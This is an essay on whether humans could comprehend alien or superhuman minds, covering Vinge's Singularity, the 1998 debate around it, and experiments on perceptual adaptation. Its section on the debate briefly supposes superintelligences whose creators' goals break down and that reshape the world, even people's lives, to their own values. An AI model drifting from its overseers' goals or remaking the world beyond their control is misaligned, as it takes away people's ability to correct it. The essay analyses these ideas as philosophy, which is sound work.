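# Can humans imagine and adapt to radically new realities, and does that make alien minds comprehensible?

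## What does it mean to call a mind or a world incomprehensible?

Philosophers, scientists and novelists disagree about whether humans could understand an alien mind, meaning any mind, whether extraterrestrial, animal or machine, that does not share human biology, development or society. They also disagree about whether humans could understand an alien world, such as a far future that alien minds had rebuilt to suit themselves. Some writers think such minds and worlds are beyond human understanding, as the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought superhuman intelligence was. One reply, called the adaptation argument here, is that people regularly adjust to what was foreign to them, so an unfamiliar mind or world need not be incomprehensible. For example, people emigrate, lose their hearing or marry into families whose habits baffle them, and after a while most of them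 manage.

How good it is depends heavily on what "incomprehensible" means, and people use the word for at least five different claims.

### Five claims

Someone who calls a mind or a world incomprehensible may mean that people

1. cannot predict it in detail (the prediction claim);
2. cannot imagine it from the inside (the imagination claim);
3. have no concepts at present that describe it (the concepts claim);
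4. could not understand it even if a patient teacher explained it (the teaching claim);
5. could not live with it (the coping claim).

Each can be true while the other four are false, and small domestic cases are enough to see this.

We can fail to predict something we otherwise understand. Hayek (1974), in his Nobel lecture in economics, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, gives the example of a ball game between a few players of about equal skill. A spectator who knows the players well still cannot predict the score, because it depends on particular facts, such as how alert each player is. Yet she knows what it is like to run for a ball, has the concepts needed to follow the game, could learn any rule she had missed, and enjoys watching. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, point out that if a natural process is truly random, even a godlike mind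 would fail to forecast it, so the failure is not evidence of a weak intellect.

Imagining from the inside means representing what an experience would be like for the one who has it. The philosopher David Lewis's example is Vegemite, the yeast spread. A man who has never tasted it does not know what it is like, and Lewis (1983), in his postscript to *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, grants that no lessons in physics or physiology would teach him. But if his wife eats it every morning, he can still predict what she will have for breakfast, describe the spread, understand its chemistry, and live comfortably with it in the house.

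The most famous case is the bat, which navigates by sonar. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (1974) tries picturing himself with webbed arms, hanging upside down in an attic, and concludes that this tells him only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. In a footnote, he distinguishes two kinds of imagination. We imagine something perceptually by putting ourselves in a state like the one we are in when we perceive it. We imagine something sympathetically by putting ourselves in a state that resembles the thing itself, which works only for mental states. Imagining a bat's experience from the inside requires the sympathetic kind, so even a vivid picture of a bat in flight doesn't help.

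Incomprehensibility is a matter of degree. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking or tapping a cane, and Nagel wonders whether someone who knew what that was like could use it to form a rough idea of what a bat's sonar is like. He places other people and other species on a single continuum of distance from oneself. Philosophers also disagree about how limited imagination is in human cases. *Familiar transformative experiences* (2023) lists six who think people can imagine even life-changing experiences before having them.

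Nagel and Lewis disagree about what a man who has never tasted Vegemite lacks. Nagel thinks there are facts about experience, such as a bat's, that human concepts may never capture. Lewis thinks the man is missing no fact. *What Experience Teaches* (Lewis 1988) argues that knowing what an experience is like consists in being able to remember, imagine and recognise it. If Lewis is right, a zoologist who knew everything about bat sonar but could not imagine experiencing it would lack a skill, and her knowledge of bats might still be complete, which would be impossible if Nagel is right. Both agree that lessons alone do not teach someone what Vegemite tastes like, and this is enough to distinguish the claim about imagination from the others.

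Saying that someone lacks the concepts to describe something is a more modest claim than it sounds. A six-year-old who can read a tide table knows to the minute when the water will reach the harbour steps, but she can't describe what moves it because she has no concept of gravitation. She will learn that at school. She already lives beside the sea without trouble, and a tide has no experiences for her to imagine. In Nagel's more extreme example, a pre-Socratic philosopher who is told that matter is energy would have no idea how that could be true, because the theory behind it did not exist yet.

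The teaching claim is much stronger. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) reports that writers who believe in permanent limits to human understanding often use the example of dogs, which will never understand prime numbers. A dog may still live contentedly with a number theorist and predict her walks. But the dog also lacks the concepts, so the example doesn't isolate the teaching claim. A phone contract of ten million clauses, each in plain English, would be a case where only the teaching claim holds. No customer could grasp how all the clauses affect one another, however well a lawyer explained them. Yet she has the concepts for each clause, her bill is the same every month, and she was comfortable signing the contract.

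A person can understand something and still be unable to cope with it. Suppose a tenant lives above a nightclub. He knows when the music will start, knows from experience what it is like to be on the dance floor, and understands how a loudspeaker works, but he moves out because he cannot sleep. The nightclub is incomprehensible to him only if the word means that he cannot cope with it, since he can predict it, knows what it is like, and understands how it works.

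These claims often go together. A mind that nobody could learn to understand would usually also be impossible to describe with present concepts, and it would probably be hard to predict. But each claim needs its own argument, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

### Two kinds of understanding

The teaching claim has a further ambiguity in it, because "understand" has two senses. Representational understanding means having a correct description or theory of something, whether or not it feels intelligible. Intuitive understanding means finding something intelligible without having to work it out each time. (Vlerick and Boudry call the intuitive kind "psychological"; the 2020 paper has "imaginative".)

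A tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, illustrates the gap between describing something and picturing it. Mathematicians can derive how many faces, edges and vertices it has and describe its symmetries, but it is doubtful that any of them can picture one the way anybody can picture a cube. Boudry and colleagues make the same point with curved space-time. Physicists have a correct account of it, since phone navigation depends on that account, but they do not picture the curvature as easily as a falling apple.

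People can also have intuitive understanding without representational understanding. A student can grasp Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Sun goes round the Earth, and find it natural. Because the theory is false, he understands it intuitively but has no representational understanding of the solar system. Vlerick and Boudry conclude that feeling we understand something is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a true account of it. That seems right, and it weakens both sides of the dispute over alien minds, because bewilderment is poor evidence that something is beyond us, and finding it natural is equally poor evidence that we have got it right.

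Representational understanding requires more than knowing a true sentence. Many people learn early that matter is energy but, as Nagel remarks, most never form a conception of what makes this true. Vlerick and Boudry accordingly require a coherent web of representations that fits the relevant facts, so someone who can only repeat what an alien told her would not have this kind of understanding.

Intuitive understanding differs from imagining something from the inside, although both involve a sort of familiarity. A beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results. An expert has an intuitive understanding because she can often tell what sort of answer to expect before she calculates. She can do this without imagining being an electron, which presumably has no experience to imagine.

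### Now or ever, one person or many, outline or detail

Any of the five claims can be about the present or about all time. Vlerick and Boudry use the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between problems, which people have not solved but could, and mysteries, which they could not solve even in principle. Only claims about mysteries concern cognitive closure, the thesis that a mind's make-up permanently prevents it from grasping some truths. A fact that humans never discover need not be a mystery in this sense. Nagel observes that transfinite numbers (numbers for the sizes of infinite collections) would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Georg Cantor discovered them.

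A thought experiment by Boudry and colleagues suggests that the claim that a mind will never understand something needs more support than the mind's present inability to understand it. They imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists who visit the Earth 40,000 years ago and find a species with a brain suited to middle-sized objects, low speeds and weak gravity. The visitors report that these creatures will never grasp curved space-time unless their biology changes. Humans later grasped it without significant biological change. The story does not prove that human understanding has no limit, because it is invented and uses a forecast already known to have failed. A visitor who predicted that dogs would never learn about prime numbers would still seem right today. A limit might also be gradual. Boudry and colleagues expect that inquiry, if it ever runs out, will get harder with each step, like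 wading into a swamp, rather than stop suddenly, like hitting a wall.

Whether something is comprehensible also depends on who is trying to comprehend it. A person without equipment cannot detect ultraviolet light or model the climate, but people with instruments, writing, mathematics and computers do both. Probably no single scientist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that a very large team of physicists found with an enormous machine, yet Boudry and colleagues say that the scientific community understands it. They side with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who considers it a prejudice to think that only individuals understand things. Someone who asks whether she could understand an alien mind may be dissatisfied to hear that a thousand specialists each understand part of it. But crediting groups with understanding makes sense for prediction and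 theory, and a firm of lawyers with a good database might well master the ten-million-clause contract. It helps much less with imagination, because a group cannot taste Vegemite for one of its members.

Lastly, a thing may be comprehensible in outline but not in detail. Hayek used the term "pattern predictions" for forecasts of a structure's general attributes but not its individual elements. He thought economists could state the conditions under which a market would balance supply and demand, but could never predict the particular prices, because those depend on facts scattered among all the buyers and sellers. He credited sixteenth-century Spanish schoolmen with seeing this earlier, since they held that only God knew the "mathematical price". Hayek wanted the distinction to support his theory of unemployment, but the distinction doesn't depend on that theory.

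A mind can be understandable in outline but not in detail. Nagel thinks that people can form a schematic conception of a bat's experience. They can describe its sonar as a form of three-dimensional forward perception and credit the bat with some version of pain, fear, hunger and lust, but they cannot conceive of the specific character of these states. Someone could likewise know that an artificial mind was seeking electricity without knowing what it would do on a given day to get it. Whether we call such a mind incomprehensible depends partly on how much detail we choose to require.

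### Adaptation

Adaptation is a lasting change in perception, skill, feeling or belief that lets a person cope with new conditions. The four kinds are perceptual, practical, emotional and conceptual. In perceptual adaptation, a man wearing his first varifocal glasses sees the stairs sway, but the swaying stops after a week or two. In practical adaptation, a driver who moves from France to England stops reaching for the gearstick with the wrong hand. In emotional adaptation, a nurse who dreaded the burns ward becomes able to eat lunch after a shift there. Conceptual adaptation changes what a person can think without strain. The philosopher Robert McCauley, whom Boudry and colleagues quote, notes that the ideas that the Earth moves and that microbes can kill once seemed as contrary to common sense as quantum mechanics does now.

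A person can adapt in one way without adapting in another. The driver may be fluent at English roundabouts and still be miserable living in Leeds. Only conceptual adaptation has much to do with theory, and even there the definition only requires people to cope, which they can do with a false theory, as people who believed that the Sun went round the Earth did well enough.

Sometimes a person's standards change. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on transformative experience distinguishes learning what something is like, such as tasting durian for the first time, from a change in core values and priorities, for which its standard example is becoming a parent. Such changes make it hard to judge a person's claim that they couldn't cope with something. A woman who says she could never live on a newborn's schedule may be right about herself as she is now but wrong about the mother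 she would become, and it is not obvious which of the two should determine whether she could cope.

### What would count as evidence

A claim that nobody could ever learn something is refuted if one pupil learns it, but a thousand failures don't prove it, because the lessons may have been bad. The claim about imagination is harder to test. Someone who guesses at the taste of Vegemite can try some and find out how far off the guess was, but nobody can check a guess about a bat's experience this way.

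| Claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Prediction: people cannot predict it in detail | Forecasts of particular events, on record beforehand, that beat guessing |
| Imagination: people cannot imagine it from the inside | Advance descriptions that match what people report once they have the experience |
| Concepts: present concepts do not describe it | A correct description in terms that people already have |
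| Teaching: people could not understand it even with a teacher | Learners who start without the theory and later apply it correctly to new cases, instead of reciting it |
| Coping: people could not live with it | People who stay in the new conditions, function there and keep well over time |

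## What is the argument from adaptation, and who has made it?

Vinge (1993) predicted in *Technological Singularity* that technology would soon create minds more intelligent than any human's. He had presented the essay that March at a NASA symposium, and he said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. The new minds might be computers, networks of computers together with their users, people closely connected to machines, or people with biologically improved brains. They would then drive progress and create still more intelligent minds at shorter and shorter intervals. Vinge called this event the Singularity, a point at which people would have to discard their old models of the world.

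He gave two different reasons for thinking that people would not understand what followed. Science-fiction writers already found they could not imagine it, and humans might be to the new minds what animals are to humans. The adaptation argument is a reasonable answer to the first reason but a much poorer answer to the second.

### The wall and the dog

Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology might do. According to Vinge, they could once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but they came to feel "an opaque wall across the future" because careful extrapolation led to things they could not know, even in the near future. Even interplanetary empires now seemed to belong to beings greater than humans, as galactic empires might once have. This is evidence about what some novelists could imagine at the time, using the concepts they had and with nobody to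 teach them, but not about what they could have learned.

Vinge's comparison with animals is about capacity. Animals can solve problems and even invent things, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try out each solution in the world. People can simulate the possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations much faster still would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

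He called a mind like ours that simply ran faster "weakly superhuman", and he thought many people who speculated about superintelligence mistakenly considered only this kind. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, although he found it hard to say what. To illustrate it, he asked his audience to imagine running a dog's mind at very high speed and consider whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight.

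Anyone who appeals to adaptation has to address the example of the dog. Adaptation takes time, but the dog would presumably never understand prime numbers, however much time it had. If a human is to a superhuman mind as the dog is to us, then living beside such a mind for centuries would not help us understand it. But Vinge gave little reason to believe that this comparison holds. He admitted that he had only analogies to offer about what would happen a month or two after the Singularity.

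### Why goldfish do not understand us

Five years later, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Thirteen commented, and Vinge answered them. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians email list, whose members were keenly interested in how technology might transform human life. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) later published eight contributors' comments in print under the same title. In earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human. Vinge noticed that this group instead mostly doubted his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

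Hanson's own comment attacked that claim most directly. Vinge had compared humans faced with posthumans, our more intelligent successors, to goldfish faced with humans. Hanson objected that this treats intelligence as a ladder on which no creature can understand another much higher up. He thought theories of language, logic and computation instead suggested a sharp line between fairly general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, and far more restricted ones. Animals have impressive particular skills but can do little to abstract from their experiences or communicate them, whereas humans acquired a general ability to use language.

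On this view, goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, and how far we surpass them has little to do with it. A human trying to understand a posthuman would be in a better position, because she can already think abstractly and knows a good deal about minds in general. Hanson allowed that understanding the most capable new minds might require concepts nobody had developed yet. But he saw little reason to doubt that people could develop those concepts or have them explained, and he pointed to how much researchers had learned about quantum computers in a few years.

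This is a good objection to the goldfish comparison, but it does not show that humans can understand everything. Posthumans might have a further ability that matters as much for understanding them as language does for understanding humans, and people who lacked it would find it hard to notice what they were missing. Hanson also used "understand" broadly when he said that even really stupid computer systems could understand almost anything if people explained it in enough detail. A program of the 1990s could store a statement and draw inferences from it, but many people would hesitate to call that understanding.

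He concluded only that people could grasp the general nature of other minds, a more modest claim than some of his premises. He thought our view of the future fades into a fog of possibilities, as it usually does when people look ahead, rather than ending at a wall, as Vinge believed. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block, and that Vinge's admirers rebuked anyone who tried to think past the Singularity.

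### Predicting what a stronger mind will do

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who commented in the same exchange, took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable, and replied that a useful prediction need not be certain. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made a Clinton victory very likely. We can make such predictions whenever we have reason to think some futures are more likely than others.

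Nielsen thought that physics and computer science supply such grounds by ruling some futures out. If special relativity is correct, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is one reason to doubt that even a superintelligence could signal that fast. In 1982, physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only elementary facts known since the 1920s. People can therefore discover limits on future technology just by working out what present theories imply. Nielsen's example from computing was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of a huge circuit from a compact description of it. An ordinary computer would take too long to solve even fairly modest cases, and a more intelligent mind running on that computer would face the same constraint.

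Knowing what a mind cannot do reveals little about what it is planning. Nielsen recognized this. He called his constraints "arguably not so interesting" and was unsure whether anyone could say much about the politics or economics of a world with dominant AI. Vinge recalled having suggested that after the Singularity any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and measure success objectively, but he agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that were not.

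The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further and tried to predict what superintelligent minds would do. He expected them to spread into space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought economic reasoning would explain part of their behaviour if several of them competed. He also pointed out that anyone who believes people can know nothing about the world after the Singularity has no reason to bring it about in one way rather than another, because they can't tell which way is better.

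Bostrom's main argument was that someone who knew what superintelligences valued could say roughly where the world would end up, because they would have the technology to make the world conform to their values. Humans would create the superintelligences or become them, so they could influence those values. If the superintelligences valued pleasure, for example, they would gradually rearrange matter so that it contained as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis, the idea that history might enter one of several tracks, each leading to the state that was best according to some value. To predict the destination, one would list the values that the most influential people were likely to hold when the first superintelligence appeared.

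Bostrom did not think this would make posthumans fully comprehensible. It might be hard to compute which arrangement of matter contained the most pleasure, and people might be unable to imagine how that pleasure would feel. He conceded that posthumans could in that respect be as far beyond us as we are beyond goldfish. A zoologist can similarly predict much of what a bat does without being able to imagine how it feels to be one. Bostrom was therefore willing to accept the imagination claim while denying much of the prediction claim.

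The weak point is the assumption that we would know a superintelligence's values. Bostrom thought it would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. He could imagine one whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, although he found it hard to see why anybody would build it. Such a mind would be among the easiest to predict, but only for someone who knew its purpose. Others doubted that human values would last. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) argued at the time that goals people had imposed on a machine would probably break down as it became superintelligent, and he admitted that he had no idea what would replace them. If he was right, we would learn very little about the machine's values from knowing what its creators wanted.

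The event horizon thesis holds that the results of superintelligence will be alien and unpredictable in a way that the results of other technologies were not, so we can no more see past it than into a black hole. *Event Horizon Thesis*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, gives an argument for this view. If we could always predict what a superintelligence would do, we would be superintelligent ourselves, and we are not.

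Chess shows how much this argument proves. A club player facing a grandmaster cannot always predict his next move. If she could, she could play as well as he does. But she can be almost certain that she will lose, because she knows that he is trying to win and is a much better player. LessWrong's entry makes the same point about superintelligence: if we can predict its goals, we can predict that it will probably achieve them, even if we do not know how.

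Her prediction depends on his goal, and she would be wrong if he had privately decided to let her win. It also depends on the gap in skill between them, since the result would be much harder to predict if he were playing another grandmaster. And even if she knows he will win, she knows little about what the board will look like at the end. Goals outside chess often leave the outcome even more uncertain. Someone who knew that a superintelligence wanted people to be happy would still not know whether they would be living in cities or lying in tanks.

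Chess also shows the difference between predicting a move and understanding it. After the game, the grandmaster can explain to the club player why he gave up a bishop, and she may fully understand although she would never have found the move. So even if the event horizon argument shows that people could not always predict a superintelligence, it leaves open whether they could understand its actions once somebody explained them.

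### What Vinge conceded

In his replies to the commentators, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that this would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". That is much milder than "unknowable". He also explained that he had borrowed the word "singularity" to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary, which implies that such a place can still be described.

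In *Singularity*, a message to the email list on 7 September, Hanson (1998) found the milder wording hard to object to and granted that there might be styles of cognition radically different from ours. He thought the remaining dispute was about speed. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that their descendants might become very hard to envision over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

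The speed of change also matters to the adaptation argument, because people take weeks, years or generations to adjust to new conditions. Vinge wrote that the change might come "in the blink of an eye". Max More, another commentator, thought this unlikely, since a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and firms, and physical changes would take time. If More is right, people would have some chance to get used to each stage before the next. Vinge hoped for a slow transition because it would be much safer, but he expected a fast one.

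Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's central point, that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way. Intuitively, he still favoured the strong version of his claim. But he acknowledged that several of his points rested on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, especially on analogies with distributed computer systems, in which many machines share a task.

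Vinge had also come to find a "more level-headed" view increasingly plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no more intelligent than a person, while an enormous amount of unconscious processing supplied it with ideas. Such a creature would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge found this fairly easy to imagine, because people already rely on a great deal of unconscious mental work. But we might get on well with the conscious part and still understand nothing of the processing that made the creature superhuman, much as a person can know a chief executive well and have no idea how the company works.

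Vinge attached a short 1996 essay to his replies, offering it as one possible "flavor of unknowability". In it, he wrote that the post-human era would in a sense be beyond human knowing, because its major players would be like gods compared with us. He then described billions of linked minds that would join together to work on very complex problems and break up into smaller ones when that was more efficient. He modeled this on bacteria, which already exchange genetic material across very different types, and on business corporations, which already change size and pass on the knowledge of failed competitors. The description may be quite wrong, but an ordinary reader can follow it, which is some evidence that even Vinge's strangest future was partly comprehensible in outline.

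Some contributors to the email list preferred to speak of a horizon. In a selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Michael Lorrey suggested that a singularity is just the limit of what a given person can foresee, and that it moves away as the person advances. He thought some people alive in 1998 would already find the internet incomprehensible, while its users found it normal. He expected technology to increase human intelligence too, so people would see further as they advanced and never reach the Singularity.

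On 19 September, Vinge (1998) agreed in *Singularity* that "horizon" was a better word for the singularity from the viewpoint of someone who became greater than human. But he thought the word made it sound too much like earlier technological changes, which "the innate flexibility of the human mind" could accommodate. He expected the coming change to be about as large as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee or goldfish. He thought people with technologically enhanced minds might adapt to it easily, but he did not say the same of everyone else.

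Here Vinge accepted the starting point of the adaptation argument but refused to extend it to superhuman minds. His concession about enhanced people also helps the argument less than it seems to. Lorrey's travellers keep up with the horizon because their minds improve on the way, and Vinge doubted that they would remain the same people. He compared the change to an embryo's growth into a child. It would be odd to say that the embryo has come to understand arithmetic, even if one could describe the child as an enhanced embryo. If only a thoroughly rebuilt person could understand a superhuman mind, it is doubtful that this would count as human understanding.

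The discussion ended without agreement. On the last day, Mitchell Porter said he had found out what would really happen by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. The result was superintelligences that were fundamentally incomprehensible to humans.

### The argument in steps

None of these writers set out the adaptation argument as a series of premises. Hanson, Bostrom and Nielsen hardly used it, since they argued from abstract thought, values and physical limits, and those arguments don't depend on how well people adapt. Lorrey and Damien Sullivan came closer. Sullivan suggested that progress looks bewildering partly because we imagine watching it without changing ourselves. He found it implausible that the people causing the change, who revise their ideas all the time, would be unable to follow it. He also proposed that all undamaged humans and other sentient beings can comprehend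 the same things, though he based this mainly on the theory of universal computation and added that he might never know if he was wrong.

An essay from IEET, a technology think tank, later argued along similar lines against Bostrom's idea of superintelligence, saying that people have shown they can greatly improve their lives under radical uncertainty. That is an argument about coping, and Hal Finney's example of butterflies that avoid humans suggests that coping may require no understanding at all.

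The version below is a reconstruction that draws on what these people wrote, and none of them should be held to it.

1. People regularly adjust to what was foreign to them.
2. What people adjust to, they can come to understand.
3. Alien minds differ from these cases only in degree.

The argument can have a weak conclusion, that unfamiliarity alone doesn't prove something is incomprehensible, or a strong one, that no mind or world is beyond human understanding.

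The weak conclusion is only that the strangeness of alien minds does not settle whether we could understand them. If everything unfamiliar were incomprehensible, nobody could come to understand something that was once foreign to them. One person who used to find cricket baffling and now umpires it is enough to refute that idea, provided she really understands the game and has not merely got used to having it on television. The argument does not depend on whether people usually adjust, or whether they understand everything they adjust to. It also does not depend on how alien minds compare with cricket, because the weak conclusion leaves open whether we could understand them.

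The strong conclusion requires stronger versions of all three premises. People would have to be able to adjust to anything, because if they only regularly adjust to foreign things, the alien mind in question might be an exception. They would also have to understand whatever they adjusted to. Finally, the claim about degree would have to hold for every possible alien mind.

Even then, the strong conclusion would also require that human understanding have no upper limit. None of the three premises includes this claim, and examples of successful adjustment cannot establish it, because they all fall within whatever limit there is. Similarly, a weightlifter who has added five kilos a month for a year has not shown that she will one day lift a lorry, although a lorry differs from her barbell only in weight.

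Vinge rejected the claim that alien minds differ from ours only in degree. But whether we could understand an alien mind depends on whether doing so would take an ability that humans do not have and cannot get, and the distinction between degree and kind does not settle that. A large enough difference of degree might put a mind beyond us, as a lorry is too heavy for a weightlifter to lift. Physicists also understand electrons well, though electrons differ from us in kind.

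An intermediate position, roughly Hanson's, is that people could probably understand many alien minds in outline. An argument from adaptation for this position need not show that human understanding is unlimited, but it must show that alien minds share whatever made the familiar cases understandable. An emigrant may come to understand her new neighbours because they get hungry and embarrassed as she does and can answer her questions. If that is why, her success is little evidence that people could understand a mind that never gets hungry or embarrassed and does not answer.

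The weak conclusion is a good reply to the novelists who hit a wall when they tried to imagine the future, because people have often been unable to imagine things that they or their children later understood. It does not answer the comparison with the dog. Vinge never said that dogs fail to understand us because we are unfamiliar to them, and they have lived in our houses for thousands of years. Answering that comparison requires a reason to think that humans have an ability that dogs lack and that would be enough to understand superhuman minds. Hanson thought that abstract thought was such an ability. He may be right, but the fact that emigrants adapt happily to new countries does not show it.

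## Can people adapt to altered senses, bodies and spaces?

The adaptation argument assumes that people regularly adjust to what was foreign to them. Perception is a good place to test this because an experimenter can turn someone's view upside down in a minute and measure how they cope over the following week. Researchers have done this since the 1890s. They have also taught people to find their way by echoes, given them belts that signal north, and followed children who gained sight after years of blindness.

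Most of these people learned to act effectively in their new conditions, often within days. It is less clear how much the world came to look or feel different to them. A few changes seem to require the right experience very early in life.

### How mistakes retrain a movement

Suppose a woman puts on glasses that shift everything she sees a few centimetres to the right. She reaches for a cup and misses to the right. She sees how far off she was and in which direction, so her next reach lands closer. After enough reaches, she picks up the cup without thinking about it. When she takes off the glasses, she misses again, this time to the left.

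Psychologists call this last mistake an after-effect, and it is good evidence that she has adapted. If she had only been reminding herself to aim left, she could have stopped when the glasses came off. Instead, practice has changed the link between where she sees a thing and where she reaches, and she has to make new mistakes to change it back.

*Vision Without Inversion of the Retinal Image* (Stratton, 1897) is the most famous record of this process. For about a week, Stratton, a psychologist, looked at the world through lenses that turned the scene upside down and swapped left and right. By the seventh day, practice had mostly corrected the direction of his hand movements, but he still often reached too far or not far enough. When a friend held out a hand, for example, Stratton put his own too high. He thought this happened because the lenses had changed how far objects at each place in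 his view were from his hands, and he was still moving the distance that would have been right before.

Stratton had strong after-effects when an assistant removed the lenses. He turned the wrong way to avoid chairs and walked into them, and at the stairs he stepped up nearly a foot too soon. For the rest of the day objects seemed to sweep past whenever he moved his head, and the next morning the floor still appeared to slope.

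He adapted best while he was doing something. When he sat still, he tended to feel the unseen parts of his body where they had been before the experiment, but as soon as he rocked his chair, he felt most of them move to match what he saw. The psychology department at the University of Innsbruck ran the longest series of experiments with such glasses. Its history of that work, *The world is upside down* (Sachse, Beermann and colleagues, 2017), similarly concludes that people have to explore a changed world actively, because they need feedback from their own movements to correct what they perceive.

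Feedback is not always enough for adaptation, at least in other animals. When researchers rotated cats' eyes in their sockets, neither kittens nor adults learned to move correctly. Within a few days, the cats had almost stopped responding to what they saw.

### Does the world turn upright again?

On his seventh day of wearing inverting glasses, Stratton felt entirely at home in the scene while he paced the room, as long as he kept his legs in or near his field of view. He also enjoyed a beautiful evening for the first time since the experiment began. But he wrote that everything was right side up only while he vividly felt his body in its new position. When the old feeling of his body came back, he seemed to be looking at the scene from an inverted body. His account is more complicated than the popular claim, usually traced to him, that vision flips after a week and the world looks normal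 again.

He came to feel some parts of his body in new places more easily than others. The felt positions of his hands and feet, which he could see, changed first. He never saw his lips, and at meals he still felt them in their old place, although the fork appeared to be going somewhere else. At one point his head seemed to be buried in his shoulders almost up to the ears. When he carried a hot iron towards the place where his left hand would once have been, he felt that hand shrink from the heat, although it was several feet away.

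Researchers in Innsbruck were more confident that people can adapt. Theodor Erismann, who led the department, wore prism glasses for three weeks in 1933. On the first day, walls turned into rhombuses and cups into ellipses, but he ended his notes by calling his relation to the world "constant and secure". His student Ivo Kohler later wore reversing glasses day and night for 124 days, from November 1946 to March 1947.

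According to Sachse and colleagues, people who wore glasses that inverted the scene typically went through three phases. For up to three days everything looked upside down, and they held cups the wrong way up for someone to fill. By about the fifth day an object might suddenly look upright when they traced its outline with their fingers. From the sixth day they saw the world upright all the time and moved without mistakes. Some wearers rode bicycles and motorcycles or went on ski tours. When they took the glasses off, the world looked upside down again for a few minutes.

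Four men in Frankfurt, aged 20 to 28, repeated the experiment in the 1990s and got the same result for movement but a different one for vision. One wore prisms that inverted the scene as Stratton's lenses had, and three wore a mirror of the Innsbruck type, each for six to ten days. On the third day they could walk without a stick, and later they cycled and found their way through a crowded department store. Fine work remained slow, and on the last day they still took twice as long as before to copy a model in building bricks.

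None of the four men said that his vision had turned upright, and the test results were mostly consistent with this. One test used shaded discs. People usually assume that light comes from above, so they see a disc that is bright at the top as a bump and one that is bright at the bottom as a hollow. If the men's vision had turned upright, they should have told bumps from hollows as they did before the experiment. Three of them confused the two until the end. The fourth began to give mostly normal answers on the fifth day, but he was inconsistent. All four also read upside-down print faster than normal print throughout the time they wore the devices, because the optics turned the upside-down print the right way up for the eye. Brain scans of three of the men showed no rearrangement of the visual field map in the areas of the cortex that first process signals from the eyes.

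These measures all concern early stages of vision, which might stay fixed even if the finished experience changed. The study also tested only four men, three of whom were among the researchers running it. But the earlier Innsbruck claims depended on what wearers said they saw, and nobody had checked them with a test that did not depend on context. Those wearers also went through a period when the same object could look upright or inverted, depending on its surroundings. A candle, for instance, might look upright once the wearer noticed which way the smoke was going. The most likely explanation is that wearers adapt their movements in days and learn to interpret an inverted image so fluently that some describe it as upright, though they probably still see it inverted.

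### Sight through the skin and a sense of north

Inverting glasses alter a sense that people already have, while other devices deliver information through a different sense. In 1969 the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues reported that blind people could learn to recognise and locate objects from patterns of touch that carried visual information. Later experiments turned images into sound and signals about balance into touch.

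Users pick up some of this quickly but perceive finer detail only after long practice, and they do better if they handle the device themselves. It is disputed whether they come to see with their skin. König, Schumann and colleagues (2016), in *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies*, mention the objection that the skill is more like reading. A fluent reader of a recipe thinks about onions and barely notices the letters, but she can still look at them, and she has not acquired a new sense. Similarly, a blind person might know at once that a telephone is in front of him while still feeling a pattern on his skin.

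König and colleagues tried to give people a sense they had never had. Their belt contains a compass and thirty small vibrating elements, and whichever one faces north buzzes. Nine people aged 19 to 32 wore it during all their waking hours for seven weeks and spent about an hour and a half a day finding their way around outdoors. Five others did the same outdoor training without a belt.

The wearers reported a change in how they experienced the space around them, but not a feeling of a magnetic field. One wrote in the sixth week, "Space is getting wider and deeper", explaining that she now sensed landmarks beyond what she could see. Eight of the nine said they had developed a new sense of space. The wearers also came to agree more strongly with statements such as that they always knew where they were in relation to home. Their ratings rose by about a tenth of a point a week on a five-point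 scale, while those of the people without belts hardly changed.

A test of navigation gave a less impressive result. Participants memorised numbers while the researchers led them along winding paths, and then tried to walk straight back to the start. After seven weeks, neither group had improved significantly. The belt wearers' average did improve, but with only nine wearers the study may have been too small to detect a modest gain. The changes in experience are also hard to interpret, because everybody who wore a belt knew that it was supposed to do something, and nobody in the other group wore a dummy.

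It is also uncertain how automatic the new sense became. Some wearers wrote that they used the signal without being aware of it, but the group's ratings of statements about noticing the belt and concentrating on it rose over time. The evidence from sleep was mixed too. On the first night of training, the wearers spent more time in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. Earlier research had linked such an increase to learning skills. But another measure of brain activity during sleep changed in the opposite direction to what the researchers had predicted.

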